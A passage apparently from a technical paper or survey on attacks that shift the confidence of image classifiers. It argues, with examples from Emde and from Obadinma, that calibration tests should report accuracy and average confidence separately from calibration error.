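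Conclusions about a defence can reverse depending on whether the attack raises or lowers confidence. Emde and colleagues' adversarially trained ImageNet network became better calibrated when an attack raised all its confidence scores and worse calibrated when an attack lowered them.

Tests should also report accuracy and average confidence separately from calibration error. Obadinma and colleagues averaged the outputs of a ResNet-50 and a ViT, then tested this ensemble on images from a PGD underconfidence attack on the ViT. The ensemble's ECE rose only from 0.028 to 0.048, but its average confidence fell from 0.920 to 0.637. Its Kolmogorov-Smirnov calibration error was only 0.014. That error can't be smaller than the gap between average confidence and accuracy, so the ensemble's accuracy must have dropped from about 92% to about 64%. The attack had preserved the ViT's labels but not the ensemble's,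 and the ensemble stayed calibrated only because its confidence and accuracy fell together.
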